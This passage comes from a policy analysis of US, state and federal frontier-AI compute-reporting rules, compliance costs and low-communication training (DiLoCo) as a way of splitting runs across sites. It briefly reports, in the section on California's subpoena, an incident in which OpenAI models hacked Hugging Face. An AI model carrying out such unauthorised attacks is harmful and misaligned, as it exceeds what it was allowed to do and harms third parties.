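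Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. Whoever was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute gives developers a reason to make fewer promises in their frameworks, or at least to word them more carefully.

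California's later action against OpenAI was more formal, but its connection to SB 53 is unclear. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into cybersecurity risks, including an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to "California laws" but does not name SB 53. In CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke any rule.

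Both cases began with models that the public or the developer already knew about, and neither concerned an unreported training run. They therefore provide little evidence of California's ability to discover one.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and requires almost the same framework and transparency report. A developer could probably use one set of documents for both states, with some extra detail for New York.

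The bill text from the New York State Senate differs from California's law in several ways that affect the workload:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risk | Developer can set a reasonable alternative to every three months | State office must agree to the alternative |
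| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Contribution to the regulator's costs | None | A proportional share |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The shorter incident deadline may require staff to be available at weekends. The disclosure statement is more routine. A large developer gives its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, and must update the statement if the information changes materially. A large developer without a current statement is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

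This registration is the closest either state comes to a compute report. It identifies to an authority the companies that work with frontier models, but the statute does not list a compute figure among the required contents. The office can require further information, so it might ask for one later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article, although press reports put the start of registration in November 2026.

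The New York law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A split run with even one site in New York would therefore bring the model under the law, as would releasing the model there.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports in all three state laws, including Illinois' SB 315. The main addition in SB 315 is a yearly independent audit from 2028. An audit is a larger burden than another filing because the developer must pay outsiders, give them access to evidence and answer their questions. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

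These state duties may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and its incident rules let the state accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme. In 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, says it is unclear whether the federal government will use the order to challenge the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

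## What the former US federal rules asked

President Biden set a federal compute threshold in an executive order of October 2023, before any of the three states had one. The order led to one mandatory survey and a detailed proposal for quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a rule, so no developer ever had to file a quarterly report. The proposal is still relevant to the comparison because it came closer than European or state law to requiring a compute report with few other duties.

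### From the executive order to its revocation

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

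The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry to support national defence. It also set interim thresholds so that the Department of Commerce could begin collecting reports before it had written detailed rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls and defence industry surveys, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It went to companies the Bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Bureau described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The survey appears to be the only report developers had to complete under section 4.2.

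The Bureau released its proposal for regular reporting on 9 September 2024. It published the full text in the Federal Register (2024) and invited comments until 11 October. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only what had changed since. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the reporting duty came from a presidential order, he could end it without a vote in Congress.

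### The proposed procedure

Each quarter, a company would have emailed the Bureau a list of any "applicable activities", meaning large training runs or new large clusters, that it planned for the next six months. The email would also have covered activities already under way. The Bureau would then have replied with questions. The right-hand column of this table gives invented dates for one round of correspondence:

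| Step | Deadline in the proposal | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly email | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October | Email on 15 April, covering plans up to 15 October |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions | 30 days after receiving them | Questions on 1 May, answers by 31 May |
| Correction of an incomplete email or answer | 14 days after the Bureau points it out | Bureau writes on 10 June, correction by 24 June |
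| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request | Request on 1 July, answer by 8 July |

In this illustration, the developer finishes a week before its next quarterly email is due. This is close to the worst case, because a complete and clear first answer would have ended the exchange on 31 May. But the proposal set no deadline for the Bureau's replies and allowed repeated 14-day corrections until an answer was complete.

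Under the six-month horizon, developers would have reported most planned runs twice. A developer that intended to start the example run on 1 September would have listed it in both April and July.

For seven quarters after its last reported activity, a company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report. A developer that trained one large model and then stopped would have sent seven more short emails over 21 months. Any new run or cluster in that period would have restarted the count. The European notice is due once per model, with no later confirmations.

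### What the Bureau would have asked

The proposal listed four subjects that the questions had to address:

- current and planned training or development of dual-use foundation models, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attacks;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, along with any measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives;
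- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

The fourth subject was broad, and the proposal stated that questions "may not be limited to" the list. The Bureau could therefore have asked about chip supplies or the locations of the sites in a split run, for example.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the rule as a procedural measure that would have required laboratories to do little more than send "an e-mail or two" every few months. That describes the quarterly notice well but understates the work of answering questions on security and red-teaming. Even so, the answers would have drawn mainly on records that a careful developer already kept. The proposal did not require developers to run new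 tests, publish a safety framework or reduce any particular risk. The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, but this figure is contested.

Developers would also have given up less privacy than in Europe. The Bureau promised to treat their answers as confidential business information under the Defense Production Act, which bars publication unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

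A company that failed to send a required quarterly notice might have faced a compulsory demand for the information, criminal prosecution or both, according to Mondaq (2024).

### One trigger for training runs and another for clusters

A company would have had to report if it met either of two tests, one for training runs and one for computing clusters. The Bureau changed some details between the order and the proposal:

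| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Maximum speed of the cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Links between machines | More than 100 gigabits a second | More than 300 gigabits a second |
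| Position of the machines | In a single data centre | Not specified |

The training test did not depend on where the chips were or how they were connected. It covered US companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States, so a US company could not have avoided it by training abroad. It also applied whether or not the developer released the model.

The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including both pre-training and fine-tuning, but did not specify whether successive phases formed one run or several. California counts the total across phases, but under the federal text, a developer whose pre-training and reinforcement learning each stayed below 10^26 might have argued that neither was reportable.

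The cluster test depended only on hardware. It used the machines' theoretical maximum speed, which is higher than the speed they reach in training. The proposal didn't specify a numerical precision. At 16-bit precision, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 9.89×10^19 operations a second, just short of the threshold, and another 1,200 chips would take it over. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so just over 50,000 chips would be enough.

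A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, with a peak of 10^20 operations a second, would need 29 days at 40% of that peak to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines able to complete a reportable run in about a month. A developer with half as many chips could have trained the same model in 58 days without owning a reportable cluster, but would still have had to report the run. A cloud company that rented out a large cluster would have had to report the cluster even if the company never trained a model.

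Splitting hardware between sites could have affected only the cluster test. Under the original order, two data centres counted separately however well they were connected. The 2024 proposal dropped the reference to a single data centre, so machines in different buildings could have counted as one cluster if their links were fast enough. Sites with slower links would still have counted separately, and each might have fallen below the threshold. But the developer would still have had to send the same quarterly email and face the same questions because of the run itself, so splitting the run openly would have saved it almost nothing.

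Section 4.2 also required the Department of Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report large training runs by foreign customers. The providers had much less reason than the developers to keep a run secret.

### Objections to the design

The Bureau said that a quarterly schedule would give the government timely information and ease the burden on companies by letting them plan ahead. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. Each email covered the following six months, so two a year would still have included every run planned well in advance.

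Quarterly and twice-yearly reporting differed in how soon the Bureau would have learned of runs that a developer decided on at short notice. Suppose a developer decided in late April to start the example run on 20 June. The Bureau would have learned of it from a quarterly email on 15 July, a few days before training ended. With reports only in April and October, the Bureau would have learned of it about three months after training ended.

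The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, criticised the schedule for the opposite reason. It called the rule a good first step but argued that a quarterly snapshot had limited use without more context. It wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it. This would have resembled the incident reporting that Europe and California now require. It would also have cost more than preparing an email on a known date, because staff would have had to watch for such behaviour continuously.

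OpenAI was more concerned about what the questions covered than about how often companies had to answer them. It asked the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to limit how it used the answers. A fixed questionnaire would have let companies reuse much of their previous answer each quarter, avoiding the new work that open-ended questions could have required.

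Other critics objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported collecting data on the AI industry but called compute a poor measure of risk, since a model above the threshold might be harmless and one below it dangerous. It recommended thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute.

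The Bureau took the figure of 10^26 operations from the executive order, which also told the department to update it. The Bureau did not claim that models became dangerous at that point, but it stressed that the threshold would spare small companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms. This estimate answers complaints about cost, but it doesn't address complaints about risk.

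The Bureau wanted to hear about training runs up to six months before they began, when there was no model to test, so a performance threshold would have been a poor fit. The Bureau could still have used test results to decide how many questions to ask after the first notice.

The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, where informal contributors may not know who "owns" a model. At a threshold of 10^26, this problem was unlikely to arise because few informal groups could pay for the example run. It could have become more serious if compute had become cheaper and the Bureau had left the threshold unchanged.

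The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, criticized the legal basis, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law, unsuited to peacetime reporting with no direct link to defence production. Bullock thought the policy argument reasonable but the legal one weak, because Congress had defined "national defense" to include matters such as critical infrastructure. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

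None of the leading laboratories that commented opposed mandatory reporting as such. This suggests that they would not have paid a large sum to avoid the notice and questions. The evidence is limited, because the companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and had reason to sound cooperative.

### The federal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require US developers to report training compute. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary review in which the government can examine a new model for 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The order selects models by their ability to carry out cyber operations. It contains no compute figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and leaves the criteria to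 the director of the National Security Agency. The White House accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

The government can still intervene in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

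The Bureau of Industry and Security also has a binding export control on computing power, in force since 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the Bureau adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads. The rule therefore treats separate sites as one facility, which the 2023 order did not do, but it does not require American developers to report their training runs.

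Congress may create new duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports from developers of advanced AI (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both houses in November, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). For now, a developer in the United States that wants to avoid compute-based duties has only state and foreign law to consider.

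## What compliance costs in hours and money

### The report alone

The most direct official estimate of the cost of compute reporting comes from a federal proposal that never took effect. In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that quarterly reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, of which it counted at most 15. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or roughly two working weeks per quarter. Among five, it would be 1,000 hours each.

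The Bureau did not convert the hours into dollars, so the cost depends on whose time they represent. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives a range of hourly rates, most of them from an official assessment of Californian privacy rules. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) expected one federal employee working on AI guidelines to cost $270,000 in 2025, which is $150 an hour over a working year of 1,800 hours.

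| Whose time | Dollars per hour | Cost of 333 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, official wage | 42.67 | $14,000 |
| Mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, official wages | 56.40 | $19,000 |
| Lawyer, official wage | 100.61 | $34,000 |
| Cybersecurity consultant, market rate | 148 | $49,000 |
| Federal employee working on AI guidelines, full cost | 150 | $50,000 |
| Front-end software engineer, market rate | 395 | $132,000 |

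At $150 an hour, the report costs about $50,000 a year, including answering the Bureau's questions about security and test results. The European notice is much shorter and due only once per model. Forty hours of work on it would cost $6,000.

Industry groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had surveyed its members, wrote that each report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, red-teaming, demand forecasting and the legal department. It asked for yearly reports instead but offered no estimate of its own. The Bureau's figures imply an average of at least 333 hours per company, since the same total divided among fewer companies means more hours for each. The Chamber mistook 333 hours for the Bureau's maximum per company.

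Rinehart found one critic who estimated the cost in dollars. Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that companies might each spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that is 3,800 to 5,400 hours. A company at the top of this range would need more hours than the Bureau expected from the whole industry. Pundi X is not a frontier developer, and Rinehart does not say how Wan arrived at the figures.

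Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply with the federal rule in the first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. These answers, together with similar exercises on two Californian rules, led him to suspect that official estimates are systematically too low. But ChatGPT's answer was about 16% below the Bureau's estimate of 333 hours, and Grok's was about 14% above it.

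The exercise is weak evidence. The rule never took effect, so the chatbots had no records of companies complying with it. The proposal includes the 5,000-hour estimate, so a chatbot that had read it may have started from that number. The answers differ fourfold, and no one can check which is closest. Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic" and uses them only as a rough check.

He has better support for his distrust of official figures. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found serious errors, including one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The Bureau's 5,000 hours could therefore be badly wrong, but the error would have to be very large to matter to a frontier developer. Even Claude's 1,140 hours would cost only $171,000 at $150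 an hour.

### An early estimate of the triggered duties

The most detailed public estimate for the triggered duties dates from before the EU AI Act was final. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that works on AI governance, put compliance at 0.42% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^25 operations, and at 0.07% for a model trained with 10^26. For the larger model, the costs break down as follows:

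| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Three operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year and two red-teamers at about €425,000, all for 5.3 months | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | 30 days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, 1.5 employees to support them for three months, €30,000 in fees, and a 90% chance of having to repeat the exercise | €410,000 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | A flat sum adapted from a 2021 study by the European Commission | €360,000 |
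| Total | | €1.41 million |

The memo assumes that internal evaluation takes three months for a model at 10^24 operations and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. One external evaluation costs about €216,000, made up of €83,000 for the experts, €103,000 for the employees who support them and €30,000 in fees. The 90% chance of a second evaluation raises the expected cost to about €410,000. The total of €1.41 million is about $1.5 million at the memo's exchange rate.

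The percentages are tiny partly because The Future Society compared this sum with the price of an entire cluster. Its total investment at 10^26 operations is almost €2 billion, including €1.36 billion for chips and €583 million for other hardware. It ignored the hardware's remaining value after training, although a developer could reuse it for later models. The same $1.5 million is 1.1% of the $139 million of chip time in the example run, about 15 times the published share. At 10^25 operations, compliance would cost about $1.1 million, or nearly 8% of the $14 million of chip time. The amounts in euros are therefore more useful than the percentages, which depend heavily on whether the comparison is with the whole cluster or only the chip time.

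The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act, a version that never became law. The Future Society chose Article 28b as the heaviest set of duties then under negotiation and called the result an upper bound. The estimate can't be treated as an upper bound for the law that followed, because it omits the serious incident reports and regular Model Report updates that the final Act and the Code of Practice require. It also omits the cost of protecting model weights.

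The Future Society was arguing for regulation when it published the memo, shortly before the last round of negotiations. It used the memo to recommend stricter duties than those under negotiation, for models trained with 10^24 operations or more. Some of the memo's assumptions raise the cost estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and frequent second evaluations. But The Future Society described the calculations as "back-of-the-envelope", and they are now mainly of historical interest, though the list of tasks is still a useful starting point.

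### Estimates and staffing evidence from 2025 and 2026

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used the same method for the RAISE Act, asking the leading chatbots to estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates for a frontier developer were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 an hour, that is about $160,000 to $420,000 in the first year and $42,000 to $240,000 a year afterwards.

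Rinehart opposed the bill and wrote for AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, but his figures are well below those of The Future Society, which wanted more regulation. The two estimated costs for different laws, and the chatbots Rinehart used had no more data on compliance with this law than with the federal rule.

New York also eased the bill's requirements after he made his estimate. The version he used required regular third-party audits, but the signed text does not, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the later amendment cut the penalties and limited the heavier duties to companies with large revenues. The same method applied to the final text would probably give fewer hours.

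*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two other estimates of what the EU AI Act could cost: up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% comes from a 2021 study, written before the draft Act had separate duties for general-purpose models. For the example run, 17% would be about $24 million. But the cost of checking and documenting a model does not rise in proportion to the number of chips, so a percentage calculated for other kinds of AI system is a poor guide to the cost for a frontier model.

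No frontier developer appears to have published its budget or staff numbers for complying with these laws. There is better evidence on the cost per person. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, wanted to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. The Future Society's red-teamers earned almost as much in salary alone. For specialists, $500,000 per person is therefore a plausible round figure, although a compliance team would also include cheaper staff.

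OpenAI's lobbying is indirect evidence of what complying with the state laws costs. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal law that would adopt the approach of California, New York and Illinois and override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI probably wouldn't have proposed this if it found the duties ruinous. But it also stood to gain a single set of rules, so its support doesn't prove that compliance is cheap.

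### Work that developers already do

Counting all of a developer's safety spending as a cost of the law would greatly exaggerate that cost. Suppose a developer employs 40 people to test its models and write system cards, and would keep 37 of them without the law. At $500,000 per person, the team costs $20 million a year, but the law accounts for only $1.5 million of that, the cost of the other three people.

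The Future Society tried to count only the extra work that compliance requires. Its estimate includes five internal evaluators in addition to the red team each company already had. It leaves out the cost of training models to avoid harmful speech, since developers did that anyway to satisfy their users and existing laws.

The amount of extra work depends on the law. CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary commitments, and found that the bills that became law resembled what the industry was already doing. The more demanding bills failed. For a developer that already publishes a safety framework and system cards, the added cost of complying in California and New York is probably low. Illinois is a partial exception because its law requires outside audits.

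The European duties add more work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code's safety and security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Developers may since have made some of this work routine, but any of it they would stop doing without the law is still an added cost.

The two sides in New York disagreed about how much extra work the RAISE Act would require, but neither put a price on it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said the vast majority of AI companies would not have to change much. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, complained of "layers of busy work", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Both were talking about the earlier, more demanding version of the bill. Either could be right about a particular company, depending on whether it already has a safety framework. A developer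 without one would have to pay to build nearly everything from scratch.

The incremental cost of compliance can also rise without a change in the law. If competition led a developer to abandon a voluntary test that the law also requires, the developer would then be paying for that test only because of the law.

### Costs that hours miss

A delayed release could cost more than the whole compliance team. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about $38 million in revenue, or about $2.7 million a day. The loss would be smaller, because revenue is not profit and many customers would still buy later. The loss would be most serious if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

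A developer can prepare most of the paperwork while the model is still training, so it need not delay the release. Evaluations are more likely to cause delay, because some require a nearly finished model and outside evaluators may not be available immediately. If an evaluation reveals a serious danger, a careful developer would postpone the release even without a law, so that delay should not be attributed to the law.

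Legal exposure is harder to price. A developer that tries to comply can still make a mistake. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $300 million, so even a 1% chance of the full amount would add $3 million to its expected costs, though the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for an honest mistake.

Companies also worry about what happens to the information they report. A leaked training method might cost a company far more than the staff time spent describing it. The Chamber of Commerce asked the Bureau to keep reports secure and exempt them from public records requests. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes similar objections to a proposed federal law under which licensed private organisations would audit frontier developers. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and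 data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

Answering follow-up questions takes time from people who understand the training run, who are often the ones a developer can least spare. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes this as an opportunity cost, the difference between what resources earn when spent on compliance and what they would have earned in their best alternative use. It suggests that these losses may exceed the direct costs over time because growth compounds. If a researcher who costs $500,000 a year would have produced work worth $2 million in that time, a month spent on compliance costs the company about $167,000 rather than $42,000.

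Avoiding a compute report would not protect a developer from all scrutiny. According to CSIS, the federal restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed officials' concern that one of them, Mythos, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Training compute does not appear to have been a factor, so concealing it would probably have made no difference.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. Further questions from an authority may add little to the scrutiny these companies already face.

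### How much of the work AI could take over

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will do much of this work cheaply. Its two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, both expect AI to run safety evaluations, do some red-teaming, file transparency reports, follow changes in the law, train employees and correspond with regulators.

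They also name tasks that AI would not make much cheaper. A software agent cannot guard a data centre, and some forms of red-teaming need human testers. Automation also cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

Some of the savings can already be measured. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports the cost of using Claude Opus 4.7 to check individual tasks in benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The average cost per task ranged from $0.40 to $0.80 across six benchmarks and was about $0.60 overall. At that rate, auditing 500 tasks would cost about $300, compared with $18,750 for a person paid $150 an hour who spent 15 minutes on each.

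The system only checks the tests, however. A developer still has to run the model, interpret the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that automation is inevitable because human experts cannot keep up with the scale of modern AI systems, but it proposes a field of research and does not demonstrate a finished system.

The Future Society's breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much AI could save. Suppose AI cut the cost of documentation and quality management by 80% and the cost of internal evaluation by half, while the cost of external evaluation stayed the same. The total for a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall by 43%, from €1.41 million to about €800,000. Most of the remaining money would pay for outside evaluators and the people who make the judgements. Lawyers would also still need to read AI-drafted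 documents, because the company is liable for false statements.

If AI also helped regulators read reports faster and ask more questions, developers would lose part of what they saved by automating compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that lawmakers could write duties that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, but neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has such a condition. Automation is a reason to expect lower costs later, but a developer planning a run now should budget mainly for people.

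### Three cases for one model

The evidence supports three rough cases for the example run. They include the cost of staff and outside evaluators but not the cost of delay, fines or lost trade secrets.

| Case | What the developer pays for | Calculation | Cost | Share of the $139 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | A year of quarterly reports and answers to questions | 333 hours at $150 | $50,000 | 0.04% |
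| Report and duties | Extra evaluations, outside evaluators and documentation | The Future Society's total, or three people for a year at $500,000 each | $1.5 million | 1.1% |
| High case | A large team that works only on compliance | 30 people for a year at $500,000 each | $15 million | 11% |

The newer evidence gives no strong reason to change these figures. For the first case, the chatbots' estimates range from $42,000 to $171,000, assuming the same wage. A developer that had to report only to the European Commission would pay less than $42,000.

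The middle case is less certain. It is more than three times the chatbots' highest estimate for New York's law, so it is probably too high for a developer that already has a safety framework and is subject only to state law. A developer that sells its model in Europe could pay more, especially if it must improve its security or run evaluations it would otherwise have skipped. Developers that release several models can spread some of the cost across them. If three models a year shared one set of documentation and quality management, The Future Society's total would fall from €1.41 million to about €1.17 million per model.

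The high case is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes 30 extra staff for one model, and there is no evidence that any developer needs that many. The salary assumption is reasonable, since 30 people would cost $13.9 million at AVERI's cost per person. Working 1,800 hours each, they would spend 54,000 hours on compliance, about 19 times the chatbots' highest estimate for the New York law. This case is most relevant to a developer that starts without a safety programme and has to satisfy several authorities at once.

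Compliance costs also rise much more slowly than training costs. In The Future Society's figures, using ten times as much compute raises compliance costs by 44%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. For a $1 billion model, compliance costs would equal 0.15% of the model's cost in the middle case and 1.5% in the high case.

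## How much training efficiency is lost when sites communicate rarely

In the three cases for the example run, compliance costs between 0.04% and 11% of the $139 million in chip time. The comparable figure for a split run is the share of chip time it wastes. The efficiency factor, η, is the useful training a split run gets from its chips, divided by what the same chips would deliver at one site.

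Experiments with small models suggest that splitting training across two well-connected sites loses very little efficiency and that splitting it across four loses roughly a tenth. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at the scale the laws cover, so any figure for a frontier run is an extrapolation.

### Exchanging updates at every step

In data-parallel training, each copy of the model calculates a gradient from its share of the data. The gradient has one number per parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the prediction error. The copies average their gradients and apply the same change, so they start every step with identical parameters. At each step, all the copies have to wait for the slowest chip or link.

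A gradient is about as large as the model itself. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending that over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes 16 seconds. If each training step needs 10 seconds of computing, an exchange after every step raises the total to 26 seconds, more than doubling the training time. An exchange after every 100 steps adds 16 seconds to 1,000, which is 1.6%. The general formula is:

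share of time spent computing = H × s ÷ (H × s + c)

H is the number of local steps between two exchanges, s the duration of a step and c the duration of an exchange. (The European Commission's formula for training compute uses H for the peak speed of a chip.)

| Local steps (H) | Time added by exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160% | 38% |
| 10 | 16% | 86% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 95% |
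| 100 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

At this step length, the example run would take 250,000 steps. At H = 100, the sites would exchange results 2,500 times and spend about 11 hours of the month waiting.

This calculation leaves out several things that would increase the wait. The usual method of averaging, a ring all-reduce, sends roughly twice the size of the gradient over each participant's link (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). That would raise the wait at H = 100 from 16 to 32 seconds. A larger model also takes longer to send. At 500 billion parameters, a plausible size for the example run, one exchange would take 80 seconds. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but the sites still have to exchange all the parameters, so there is more traffic for each second of computing.

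Other omissions work in the opposite direction, because sites can compress what they send and keep training while the data travels. Most importantly, the formula assumes that copies training separately for 100 steps learn as much as copies that combine their updates after every step, but they usually learn slightly less.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind from techniques for training one model across many phones or other small devices. It has two layers of training. Each site trains its own copy in the ordinary way, and an "outer" update occasionally brings the copies back together. One round with M sites works as follows:

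1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site m trains its copy for H local steps on its own data and ends with parameters θ_m. It uses AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and the chips inside the site still exchange updates at every step.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
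5. The outer update first adds the average to a running total of earlier changes, v_new = μ × v_old + Δ, and then moves the shared parameters, θ_new = θ_old − r × (Δ + μ × v_new).
6. Every site replaces its copy with θ_new and begins the next round.

Only the averaging in step 4 uses the slow links between sites. The running total v is called momentum, and μ, usually 0.9, determines how slowly old changes fade from it. The outer learning rate, r, determines how far the shared model moves in each round.

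Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and, after H steps, is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the shared parameter to 0.92. With r = 0.4 and μ = 0.9, the first outer update moves it by only 0.061, to about 0.94. If the average change is 0.08 again in the next round, the second update moves it by 0.087. Updates therefore grow when successive rounds point in the same direction and shrink when the direction reverses.

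Douillard and colleagues tried several outer updates. This type of momentum, called Nesterov momentum, worked best, and plain averaging did poorly. The choice is based more on experiment than on theory, because the averaged change summarises many steps taken from different positions and so is not a true gradient.

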